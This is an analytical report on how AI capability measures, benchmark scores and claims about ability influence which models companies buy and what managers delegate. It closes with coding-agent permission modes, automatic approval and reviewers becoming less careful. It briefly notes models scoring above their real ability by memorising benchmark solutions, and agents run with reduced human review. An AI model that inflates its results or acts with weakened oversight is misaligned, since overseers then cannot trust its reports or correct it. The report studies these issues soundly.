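METR also produces one of the most widely quoted measures of AI ability, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on every task and times people doing the same tasks. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

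*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest results in November. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

The 27-hour figure is how long the task would take a human expert, and the AI system may take much more or much less time. More importantly, METR predicts that the model will fail half the time on tasks of that length. Readers can easily misread the figure as meaning that a manager can leave the system to work alone for 27 hours.

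For this reason, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed four times out of five. This is much shorter than the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, a model from 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which is less than a fifth as long.

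METR's curve extends this calculation to other success rates. It predicts a chance of success of 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here t is the human time a task takes, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two GPT-5 figures give a β of about 0.81. With the same β, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, 90% on tasks of just under two hours, and 99% on tasks of about six minutes. METR has not measured these values, and newer models may have a steeper or shallower curve. The 99% figure is an especially long extrapolation from the data. Even so, a company that needs 99% reliability should not plan around the headline 50% horizon.

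The kind of task matters as much as the success rate. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported that time horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because of poor perception. At that ratio, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to between 16 and 40 minutes, though the ratio comes from older models and may have narrowed since. People with good eyesight hardly think of seeing as a task, so a manager who knows that a model does well on difficult science questions may not think to ask whether it can read a crooked scan of an invoice. People also find making coffee easy, but METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's real-world horizon for it at only about two minutes. Tasks that call for judgement are even harder to summarise in hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*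 (2026) describes one part of METR's November update in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

The number is also imprecise. In March 2026, the best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long people would take on them instead of measuring it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so the published figures are not necessarily too high. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of progress is a more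 reliable result than any model's horizon.

Time horizons give some support to the idea that what is hard for people is hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Human difficulty is therefore a better guide to AI performance in software than it was in the school mathematics experiment, but only when tasks differ greatly in how long they take people.

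### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that completes clearly specified research assignments under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

"Intern" is a modest role label that correctly suggests the need for supervision. Over the preceding six months, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. But a manager would also expect an intern who can complete a project of several days to be dependable on a task of two or three hours, and the definition includes no success rate for either.

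OpenAI published success rates for its agents in November, in its second *Research acceleration* post (2026). In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate was 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In March, the estimates were 23% and 13%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise does not measure improvement in the agents alone.

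The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and at 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. This gap would not surprise someone thinking of a human intern, since writing that code is probably harder for people too. The headline may affect which figure a lay reader remembers. Udinmwen's (2026) TechRadar story was headlined *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but its page title led with the 46%.

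In METR's tests, public models reached a 50% success rate on tasks of up to 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of real tasks of two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which matching models succeed 80% of the time, and puts the METR-based estimates at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure. Naam derived those estimates from a broader index of benchmark scores, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The two measures also count different things, because a researcher may step in on a real task when an agent would have managed alone, and some real tasks may be impossible. Even so, a buyer whose work resembles that of OpenAI's researchers would learn more from OpenAI's 46% than from METR's 27 hours.

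If a company gives agents 100 tasks of two to four hours, leaves them alone and gets the same success rate as OpenAI, it should expect 46 good outputs and 54 that are wrong or incomplete. Nobody knows in advance which 54, so reviewers have to check all 100 to catch every failure. If they checked only 54 at random, they would find about 29 of the failures and miss the other 25. Whether checking all 100 is worth the money depends on what a review costs and what a missed error costs.

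Breaking the rate down by kind of work helps the company decide what to delegate. It could give agents the monitoring tasks and leave the serving code to its engineers. That would cut the expected failures from 75 to 21 in every 100 tasks, but reviewers would still have to check all 100 monitoring reports to find the 21.

The number of outputs that reviewers must check falls only if something about an output shows that it is bad. If agents stopped and reported being stuck on half of the 54 failed tasks, 27 tasks would go straight back to a person and 73 would look finished. Of those 73, 27 would still be wrong, and reviewers would have to check all 73 to find them.

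## Do published benchmarks decide which models companies buy?

Companies that build AI into their own software usually pay by the token, so their use of each model leaves a detailed record. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) analysed two such records in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. One came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through a single connection. The other came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and showed which models individual firms used between July 2023 and June 2025. The researchers took their test results from the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from eight benchmarks.

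Models with about the same score sold at very different prices, sometimes a hundred times apart. A model one point higher on the index cost 3.9% more on average, but differences in score accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in price. Open models, whose developers had published the files needed to run them, cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score, yet closed models processed most of OpenRouter's tokens throughout 2025.

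In December 2025 the best model available scored over 70 out of 100 on the index, but about nine-tenths of tokens went to models scoring around 60 or less. The models used for programming had an average score of 51, and those used for translation averaged 32. Average prices ranged from $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation to $0.16 for legal work. Users were not simply paying more where errors were expensive, since a mistake in a legal document usually costs more than a badly ranked web page.

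In any given month, more than half of the firms on Azure used only one model. Most of the others relied on a single model for over 90% of their use, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were only experimenting with the rest. But Azure offered mainly OpenAI's models at the time, and its records don't include what the same firms bought elsewhere. The single-model finding comes from the earlier paper, because the study's 2026 version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, uses only OpenRouter data.

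### Why sales figures can't settle the question

A model with a high benchmark score is usually better in ways that buyers can notice for themselves. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) studied votes on LMArena, a public website where a user types a request, reads answers from two models and picks the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, but people still tended to prefer answers from models with high benchmark scores.

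A company that tested models privately and never looked at published benchmarks would therefore still tend to buy models that score well on them. Sales and benchmark scores would rise together even if publishing the scores had no effect on what companies bought.

The low demand for top-scoring models is just as ambiguous. The sales data would look the same whether buyers ignored benchmarks or studied the scores closely and bought a cheaper model because they concluded it was good enough for translation.

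Demirer and colleagues studied the effect of price by comparing companies that host the same open model at different prices, so the name, abilities and benchmark scores were identical. When one host's price was 1% lower, its use was about 1.1% higher. Part of that difference may come from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts. Still, this method separates price from quality much better than comparing different models could. To study the effect of scores in the same way, researchers would need a model whose published score changed while everything else about it stayed the same.

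### What happens when a new model arrives

Companies try new models quickly. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) followed three releases on OpenRouter in early 2025 and found that use of each model jumped, then levelled off within a few weeks. Each model came out at about the same time as its benchmark scores, so the speed alone doesn't show whether customers responded to the model or the scores.

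When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, most of the customers who switched to it were already using Anthropic's models. Use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models such as GPT-4o hardly changed. A better benchmark score should have attracted other developers' customers too, but they mostly stayed where they were.

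A month later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark where Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended thinking mode, scored 60.4%. It also cost less, at $1.25 per million tokens versus $3. Developers took up the Google model quickly but still used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, had a stronger brand, or worked better with particular coding tools. However, the comparison covers only about two weeks, and Google at first limited how much developers could use the new model, so some may have wanted to use it more than they could.

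Many users also stay with an older model after a better one appears, even on OpenRouter, where switching is easy. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, an account of a workshop where Fradkin presented this research, gives three possible reasons. Testing a replacement may be expensive, companies may have built their software around the old model, or the models may differ in ways that matter to users.

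### Paying more for a lower score

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports many cases where buyers chose a model that was both worse on benchmarks and more expensive. In the summer of 2025, for example, customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than the open model Qwen 235B. Qwen scored higher on a test of graduate-level science (75% to 67%) and on a coding test (52% to 46%), and it cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1.

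Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63% to 88% less use than closed ones after allowing for price and benchmark scores, though they don't claim that being closed caused the difference. They also estimate that buyers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching to cheaper open models with higher scores. This estimate leaves out switching costs and assumes that OpenRouter's customers are typical, so it is more useful as a rough measure of how much buyers pay for things that neither price nor benchmark scores capture.

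In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle told Eastwood why companies stay with closed models. Some may have good reasons, such as the work of rebuilding software or concerns about security and regulation. Others wrongly believe that using an open model makes their private data public, or that open models perform much worse. Benchmark results that contradict the belief about performance are free to read, so buyers who hold it either haven't seen the results or don't believe them.

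The market changed considerably in 2026. In August, open models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service similar to OpenRouter (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026). On OpenRouter, Chinese models processed about 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026).

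The effect of benchmark scores on what companies buy is hard to separate from the effect of price. In June 2026, for example, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2, which came within one percentage point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a closely watched benchmark for AI agents, at about a fifth of the cost. In the model's first full week on Vercel, its daily token use grew about 27-fold, the fastest adoption Vercel had recorded that year. *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives these figures. The near-equal score may have persuaded companies to try the cheaper model, but they learned about the score and the price at the same time. The same report describes Lindy, an American AI company that moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek that month and whose chief executive talked about the fall in costs.

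Token shares also exaggerate how many companies have changed supplier. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), automated agents accounted for 79% of the platform's tokens by November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. An agent may reread its own work dozens of times during one task, so a few companies that use agents heavily can shift a model's token share, even if most buyers have never considered that model.

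### What users say about benchmarks

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) recounts that benchmarks first measured the performance of computer hardware and helped public buyers compare vendors fairly. To find out whether benchmarks still helped with decisions, the researchers interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. The interviewees worked on AI in product development, policy or research.

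All of them used scores to compare models, and a bad score generally counted for more than a good one. A research engineer described a very poor result as a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A good result was often enough for an academic paper, but people working on products wanted more evidence. One developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. Some product teams built tests from their own users' tasks, and others checked the output by hand.

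These interviews cover the models of 2024. Several of the people interviewed were also deciding whether to release or improve their own model, which is a different decision from choosing a supplier. A developer whose score suddenly falls has probably introduced a mistake and can look for it, while a buyer who sees a low score can choose another product.

For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by score or by users' votes. They report that all eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough way to narrow their choices. But by the paper's own counts, five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and only three described using them to filter models.

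Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from other people. One estimated that 90% of their model use came from recommendations. They trusted colleagues more than independent testers, and independent testers more than the companies selling the models. A benchmark score could still affect them indirectly if a colleague recommended a model after finding it on a leaderboard.

Some of the researchers also had trouble interpreting the scores. One said of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%". If computer scientists can't tell whether a four-point difference matters, a finance director probably can't either. Seven of the eight wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs. But they were students and postdoctoral researchers choosing tools for their own projects, so a company with a large budget might take more care.

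### What corporate buyers report

A larger survey of companies comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a financial interest in the answers because it invests in OpenAI. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) discloses this investment and reports answers from 100 senior executives at large companies. A survey contractor selected the executives from its own database instead of sampling at random.

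Eighty-one percent of these companies were testing or using models from at least three families. This can be consistent with the Azure data, where most firms used one model, because the survey counts any trial, however small, and includes models from every supplier. A company that tries Claude and Gemini but runs nearly all of its work on one OpenAI model would fit both findings.

The survey also found that 65% of companies preferred to buy AI products from their existing software suppliers when they could, citing trust, simpler purchasing and integration with their other systems. An established supplier can make the sale to these buyers without having the best model. Some OpenAI customers kept using older models because those still worked well enough.

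Other answers suggest a model's ability matters a great deal. Executives who used Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis often said they did so because the models had improved rapidly, and 75% of Anthropic's customers were using one of its two most advanced models at the time. The published results don't show how many executives consulted benchmarks, or whether they learned about the improvements from a published score, a trial or a sales presentation.

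### What a score can fail to measure

Buyers have good reason not to choose by score alone, because a benchmark may not measure the ability its name suggests. The extent to which a test does so is called its construct validity. A typing test, for example, has high construct validity for typing speed but low validity for secretarial work. Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) and found widespread problems in how researchers defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers.

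SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped to create in 2024, shows how a respected benchmark can lose its value. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves one if its changes to the code pass automated tests. For a time, it was one of the main scores in announcements of coding models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

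Remembering solutions from training raises a model's score above its real ability, while faulty tests lower its score by rejecting correct work. Suppose the tests for one problem in ten rejected every correct answer except the one the project had originally used. A perfect programmer would score about 90%, but a model that had memorised the original answers could score 100%, so a buyer who compared their scores would choose the wrong one.

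FrontierCode 2.0, the source of Claude Fable 5.2's headline score of 49.1%, measures whether the people who maintain a software project would accept an AI system's changes. Cognition, a company that sells AI coding tools, launched the benchmark in October 2026. Code can pass every automated test and still be unacceptable, for example because it duplicates existing functions or because nobody else can understand it. For a company that has to maintain its software for years, maintainers' approval is therefore a more useful standard than passing tests.

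The change of question also means that scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable. A reader who remembers coding models' much higher scores on SWE-bench Verified might take 49.1% as a sign of decline, when the model is attempting harder tasks. Even a good measure of coding ability may be a poor guide to other work. Caoui found that, after accounting for models' other features, those with higher coding scores did better in LMArena votes on mathematics and programming requests but worse on writing and casual conversation.

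Chance affects the ranking too. Suppose five equally good models would each solve half of all tasks of a certain kind, and a benchmark tests them on 500 of those tasks. Luck alone would give each score a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If the scores varied independently, the highest would be 52.6% on average, and that model's developer could announce a lead over models that were just as good. The model that comes first has usually had some good luck as well as ability, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

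*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates the size of this problem on 14 benchmarks. On 12 of them, more than one model belonged in the leading group, and the data could not establish which was best. Correcting for luck changed the top model's score by more than one percentage point on seven of the benchmarks. A company that pays extra for the top-ranked model may be paying for a difference that would disappear with another set of tasks. Longer tests would reduce this problem but would not make the tasks more like the company's own work.

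### Restricted release as a label

A developer can also advertise a model's ability by restricting access to it. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

The restriction worked as a capability label because anyone who heard about it learned that Anthropic considered the model unusually powerful. It may have been more convincing than a slogan, since a company that limits access gives up sales. But scarcity attracts attention, and a developer can benefit from a reputation for having models too powerful to release. Readers can't tell from the restriction alone how much of it is caution and how much is marketing.

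In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI compared the label "a leap in hacking ability" with the public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws by building working attacks, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical improvement in finding flaws was less clear. A company that wants to repair its own software most needs to find flaws, so the label describes the model's value to an attacker better than its value to that company.

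In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so a customer who bought Fable 5 because of news about Mythos would not always get the ability they had read about.

We don't know whether the restriction increased demand for Anthropic's other models. The studies of OpenRouter and Azure end in 2025, before the announcement. Usage of Mythos Preview wouldn't show this either, because Anthropic chose which customers could use it.

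### Choosing the winner or making the shortlist

Judging by 2025 market data, benchmark scores don't decide which models companies buy. If they did, the highest-scoring model at each price should take most of the sales, and a new leader should quickly attract its rivals' customers. Instead, buyers paid more for models with lower scores, different models led in different uses, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's users came mainly from an older Claude model.

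More plausibly, scores help a model get onto the shortlist. By the time the Open LLM Leaderboard closed in March 2025, it had results for 4,576 models on six benchmarks, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). No company could try them all, so buyers have to narrow their options somehow. The people Hardy and colleagues interviewed used low scores to rule models out, and three of the eight researchers in Sadeghi and colleagues' study used rankings as a filter. After that, price, trials, existing contracts and colleagues' advice could decide the purchase.

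Only a few interviews support this explanation so far, and most were with people who don't buy software for large companies. The sales data are also consistent with a third possibility, that buyers build their shortlists from familiar brands and recommendations and pay little attention to benchmark scores at any stage. The researchers who had barely heard of leaderboards chose models roughly this way.

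Benchmarks could still matter a lot to sellers by influencing the shortlist. If a company tries three models and each has an equal chance of winning the contract, a score that gets a model into the trial raises its chance of a sale from zero to one in three. Rising from third place on the benchmark to first might not improve that chance any further. Sellers would then gain most from a score good enough to avoid rejection. The biggest loss for buyers would come when a faulty benchmark excludes a suitable model before they can test it.

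Researchers could use near-ties on leaderboards to test whether a model's rank affects what companies buy. When two models are so close that luck decides which comes first, they should be about equally good on that benchmark's tasks. Researchers could collect many such pairs, allow for price and brand, and compare how much companies use each model in the following weeks. If the first-place models consistently gained more customers, their rank would be the likely cause. If they didn't, but companies used models outside the leading group far less, that would suggest buyers rely on scores mainly to make a shortlist. Researchers would still have to rule out real differences in quality between the leading group and the rest.

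## Do claims about AI ability change what managers delegate and whom they plan to hire?

In *Delegating to AI*, a Harvard Business School working paper, Colaiacovo and Koning (2026) surveyed 199 founders of technology startups in North America to study how they decide which work to give AI and how many people to employ alongside it. The firms had 16 employees on average, and two-thirds sold a product or service that used generative AI, so the founders already knew the technology well.

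The founders estimated how often AI could handle customer-service inquiries as well as a skilled human. They also said how likely they would be to give the work to a person alone, to a person working with AI, or to AI alone. A person working with AI was the clear favourite, at 74% on average, compared with 42% for a person alone and 39% for AI alone. (Founders rated each option separately, so the figures don't add up to 100%.)

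Colaiacovo and Koning then randomly gave each founder either optimistic or pessimistic information about how well AI performs in customer service. Founders who got the optimistic information rated AI's performance about 5 percentage points higher than the others did, and were about 4 points more willing to delegate to AI alone. Claims about ability therefore had a small effect on willingness to delegate, but these differences don't show whether the optimistic information encouraged founders or the pessimistic information discouraged them.

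### Why 4 divided by 5 is not the effect of belief

The founder experiment may not meet the conditions for concluding that each extra point of belief in AI's ability makes a founder 0.8 points more willing to delegate. That figure comes from dividing the 4-point change in willingness to delegate by the 5-point change in belief. Economists often calculate such ratios, usually with a method called two-stage least squares. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (Vilfort and Zhang, 2023) sets out what must be true for the result to measure the effect of a belief.

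One condition is that the information changes people's decisions only through the belief the researchers measured. But pessimistic information about AI in customer service could also make a founder worry about angry customers, or doubt that AI is ready for other work. If worry about angry customers caused 2 of the 4 points by itself, the belief about performance would account for only the other 2, and the correct ratio would be 0.4.

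Even if the information worked only through that one belief, the ratio would give the most weight to founders whose beliefs changed the most. Suppose half the founders had never thought much about AI in customer service. The information moves their belief by 8 points, and each point makes them 0.5 points more willing to delegate. The other half have already tried AI with their own customers, so their belief moves by only 2 points, but each point makes them 2 points more willing. Both halves become 4 points more willing and the average change in belief is 5 points, so the ratio is 0.8. The average effect of a point of belief, counting every founder equally, is 1.25.

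This problem is common. Balla-Elliott (2023), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, reanalysed six published experiments on subjects such as choosing a degree and investing in housing. In five of them the average effect was larger than the standard method had suggested, and in two it was more than twice as large. Balla-Elliott's explanation is that people gather information beforehand about what matters to their decisions, so new information changes their beliefs less.

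Sampling error makes the ratio even less reliable. If the true difference in belief were 3 points instead of 5, the ratio would rise from 0.8 to 1.3. The ratio also describes only small changes in belief. A founder who became 30 points more optimistic after a striking product launch might respond quite differently.

### What founders' beliefs left unexplained

Even after founders had read the new information, their beliefs about AI's performance explained less than half of the variation in their willingness to delegate. Founders who thought AI matched a skilled human on about half of inquiries still differed sharply in whether they would let it work alone.

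Some of that variation is probably noise, because few people can say precisely what percentage of inquiries AI could handle. Some of it may also be good judgement, because founders who agree about how good AI is can still be right to make different choices. A startup with a dozen large clients could lose a tenth of its revenue through one bad reply, while a startup with 100,000 free users could survive many.

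### Two-minute videos for managers

Merritt, Dominski and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with managers in the United States and the United Kingdom, reported in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2026). In November 2025 they randomly assigned 1,995 people who supervised at least one employee to watch one of three videos, each about two minutes long. They analysed responses from the 1,863 who answered enough of the questions afterwards.

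The productivity video described studies in which programmers with AI finished tasks 56% faster, writers saved 40% of their time and customer support became 14% more productive. It ended by suggesting that adopting AI now could put the manager's team at the forefront. The job-loss video described research suggesting that AI could automate over half of the tasks in 46% of occupations, and a prediction by Ford's chief executive that AI would replace half of white-collar jobs. It ended by warning that adopting AI could put members of the manager's team out of work. The control video only described AI companies and their products.

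The table shows how each video changed managers' answers compared with the control video, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Productivity video | Job-loss video |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to adopt or expand AI | +0.03 | −0.43 |
| Willingness to argue for more AI | +0.11 | −0.46 |
| Staffing intentions | −0.08 | −0.21 |
| Willingness to argue for hiring and against layoffs | −0.07 | 0.00 |

The job-loss video made managers much less inclined to adopt AI. About two in three who watched it scored below the control group's average for adoption, whereas about half would have done so if the video had no effect. Staffing intentions fell less, and mainly in the United States, where the drop was 0.33 standard deviations, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.08 in the United Kingdom.

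Merritt and colleagues conclude that the productivity video had no significant average effect. The increase in willingness to argue for more AI passes the usual 5% threshold, with a p-value of about 0.04, but a simple correction for testing four outcomes raises the p-value to about 0.15. A large effect is unlikely because none of the four 95% confidence intervals extends much beyond 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

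The managers may have had little to learn from the video. Before watching anything, more than 70% were positive about AI, and about three-quarters said their teams used it at least a few times a week. The productivity studies dated from 2023, so many of these managers had probably used better systems than the ones in the video. The result is therefore weak evidence of how managers would respond to news of a large and unexpected advance.

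### Which managers responded to productivity claims

The productivity video had more effect on managers whose teams used AI less. It raised willingness to argue for more AI by 0.20 standard deviations among managers whose teams did not use AI every day, but hardly changed it among those whose teams did (−0.01). The less frequent users included teams that used AI several times a week, so they were not all beginners.

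Willingness to argue for AI also rose among managers who saw little executive support for it (+0.25) and among those with less say over their team's technology (+0.14), but it is not clear that either group responded more strongly than other managers. Plans to adopt AI did not reliably increase in any of these groups.

All these subgroup results are tentative. Merritt and colleagues split the managers by five characteristics and measured four outcomes, giving twenty comparisons for the productivity video. Three of the twenty had p-values below 0.05, all between 0.036 and 0.042, while chance alone would produce about one. The pattern makes sense, because people with less experience of AI have more to learn from a video about it, but another experiment would have to confirm it.

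### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Optimistic claims apparently influenced founders who knew AI well, but had little effect on managers. The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Founders | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 199 heads of North American technology startups | 1,863 managers in the United States and United Kingdom |
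| Message | How well AI performs in customer service | How AI affects productivity or jobs in general |
| Comparison | Optimistic against pessimistic information | Each video against neutral facts |
| Outcome | Willingness to delegate customer service | Plans for AI and staffing in the whole team |

The founders read about AI's performance on the same task they were deciding whether to delegate, whereas the managers heard about programming, writing and customer support and then answered questions about teams that might do none of these. A manager at a warehouse or a school may believe every figure in the video and still not know what AI could do there.

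The two experiments also made different comparisons. The 4-point difference in founders' willingness to delegate is between those given optimistic information and those given pessimistic information. If the optimistic information raised willingness by 1 point and the pessimistic information lowered it by 3, good news had little effect in either experiment. None of the managers' videos argued that AI performs badly, so the manager experiment cannot show how they would have reacted to bad news about performance.

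The effects may also be closer in size than they look. If the founders' answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, a 4-point difference would be 0.13 standard deviations, about the same as the 0.11 by which the productivity video raised managers' willingness to argue for AI. With only 199 founders, chance could easily account for the remaining gap.

### Do stronger claims mean more delegation and fewer staff?

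The founder experiment supports the idea that managers give more work to AI when claims about its ability are more impressive, but the effect was small and the outcome covered only one kind of work. The experiment does not offer the same support for the idea that such claims make managers want to employ fewer people.

The job-loss video is harder to fit into this view. Its claim that AI could automate over half of the tasks in 46% of occupations is, if anything, a stronger claim about ability than a 14% gain in customer support, yet managers who heard it wanted less AI. They also wanted fewer staff, but if they had planned to replace people with software, they should have wanted more AI.

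The video combined that claim with a warning about the manager's own team, so the experiment can't separate the response to AI's ability from the response to the harm it might do. Managers who watched it saw fewer benefits and more risks in AI. Merritt and colleagues estimate that these two changes in attitude account for about 70% of the fall in adoption plans, but less than a quarter of the fall in staffing intentions. They suggest that the video may have created general uncertainty. A manager unsure about the next year might well postpone both a software project and a new hire.

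Some managers responded more as the simple view predicts. Among the roughly one in four who reported little executive support for AI, the productivity video increased willingness to argue for AI and reduced staffing intentions by 0.26 standard deviations. The job-loss video lowered staffing intentions by 0.29 standard deviations among managers who already liked AI, but had no clear effect among the others (+0.05). For the two groups that lowered their staffing intentions, AI and staff may be substitutes.

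The founders' accounts of their own companies vary just as much. On average, those who used AI thought they would need 55% more employees to do the same work without it. But the median was 17%, and about 30% of founders said they would need nobody extra, so a minority with very high estimates pulled up the average. Founders who had formally built AI into their company's workflows gave an average of 91%, compared with 24% for those whose staff used it informally. They were also more likely to say that AI had helped them avoid or postpone hiring. More thorough use of AI may explain these differences, or companies whose work suits AI better may be more likely to build it in.

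Both experiments recorded what people said they would do, usually within minutes of receiving the information, but neither tracked what they then did. Merritt and colleagues list this as a question for future research. Their staffing results are especially hypothetical, because they asked managers how they would change their headcount "if you had the authority or ability to do so", which a manager might not have had. Other evidence is needed to show whether companies have actually cut staff because of claims about AI.

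### What the settings of coding agents are called

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, provide records of real delegation. Many ask for permission before each action, but users who tire of approving requests can usually choose a setting that reduces or removes them. The names of these settings are also capability labels, because they suggest how far the agent can be trusted to work alone.

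The names differ greatly in tone. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its programming tool could turn off all permission requests with an option called "dangerously skip permissions". The newer "auto mode" sounds much milder, but it also works differently, because an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look risky. OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, has modes called "Auto-review" and "Full Access".

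Users can at least tell from the name "Auto-review" that something reviews the agent's actions. The name "Auto mode" doesn't mention the check, so a new user could reasonably think that the agent acts without restriction, or that the software picks suitable settings. "Full Access" describes what the agent is allowed to reach, but users have to work out the danger themselves.

People might choose auto mode over the "dangerously" option because they prefer to have a check, so even if more people chose it, that would not show that the milder name attracted them.

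### Experience and automatic approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that new Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. At the time, the tool asked before every action by default, so these users had changed the settings.

New and experienced users had the same product, so the names of its settings probably don't explain why the share doubled. Experience is the obvious explanation, but people who reach 750 sessions are not a random selection of those who start, because anyone who had a bad time with the agent probably stopped using it long before then. Users may also have wanted fewer interruptions from the start and only later learned how to get them.

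Knowledge of the task also matters, separately from familiarity with the tool. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic used a model to rate, on a five-point scale, how much users seemed to know about the job they were doing. A novice's instruction typically led to about 5 actions by the agent, and an expert's to about 12. But experts also tend to take on different work. When Anthropic adjusted for the kind of task, its value, the user's occupation and other factors, each step up the scale was associated with only 9% more actions. That comes to about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

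People who automatically approve an agent's actions may still be supervising it. In Anthropic's February study, newer users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does after one instruction. If interruptions were independent, a four-turn session would have a 19% chance of at least one interruption at the lower rate and 31% at the higher. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users can also interrupt an agent simply because it is slow.

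*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real conversations with coding agents, found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back on the result after about 46% of their instructions. The rate was similar when they left all the code to the agent. Correcting an agent afterwards works well when it has written a bad function, but may be too late if it has deleted a database.

Experience can make people less careful as well as more skilled. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. As they gained experience, they approved a larger share of the changes and asked for fewer corrections. They also took longer over their reviews, possibly because a backlog had built up rather than because they were reading more closely.

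### Ninety-seven percent approval

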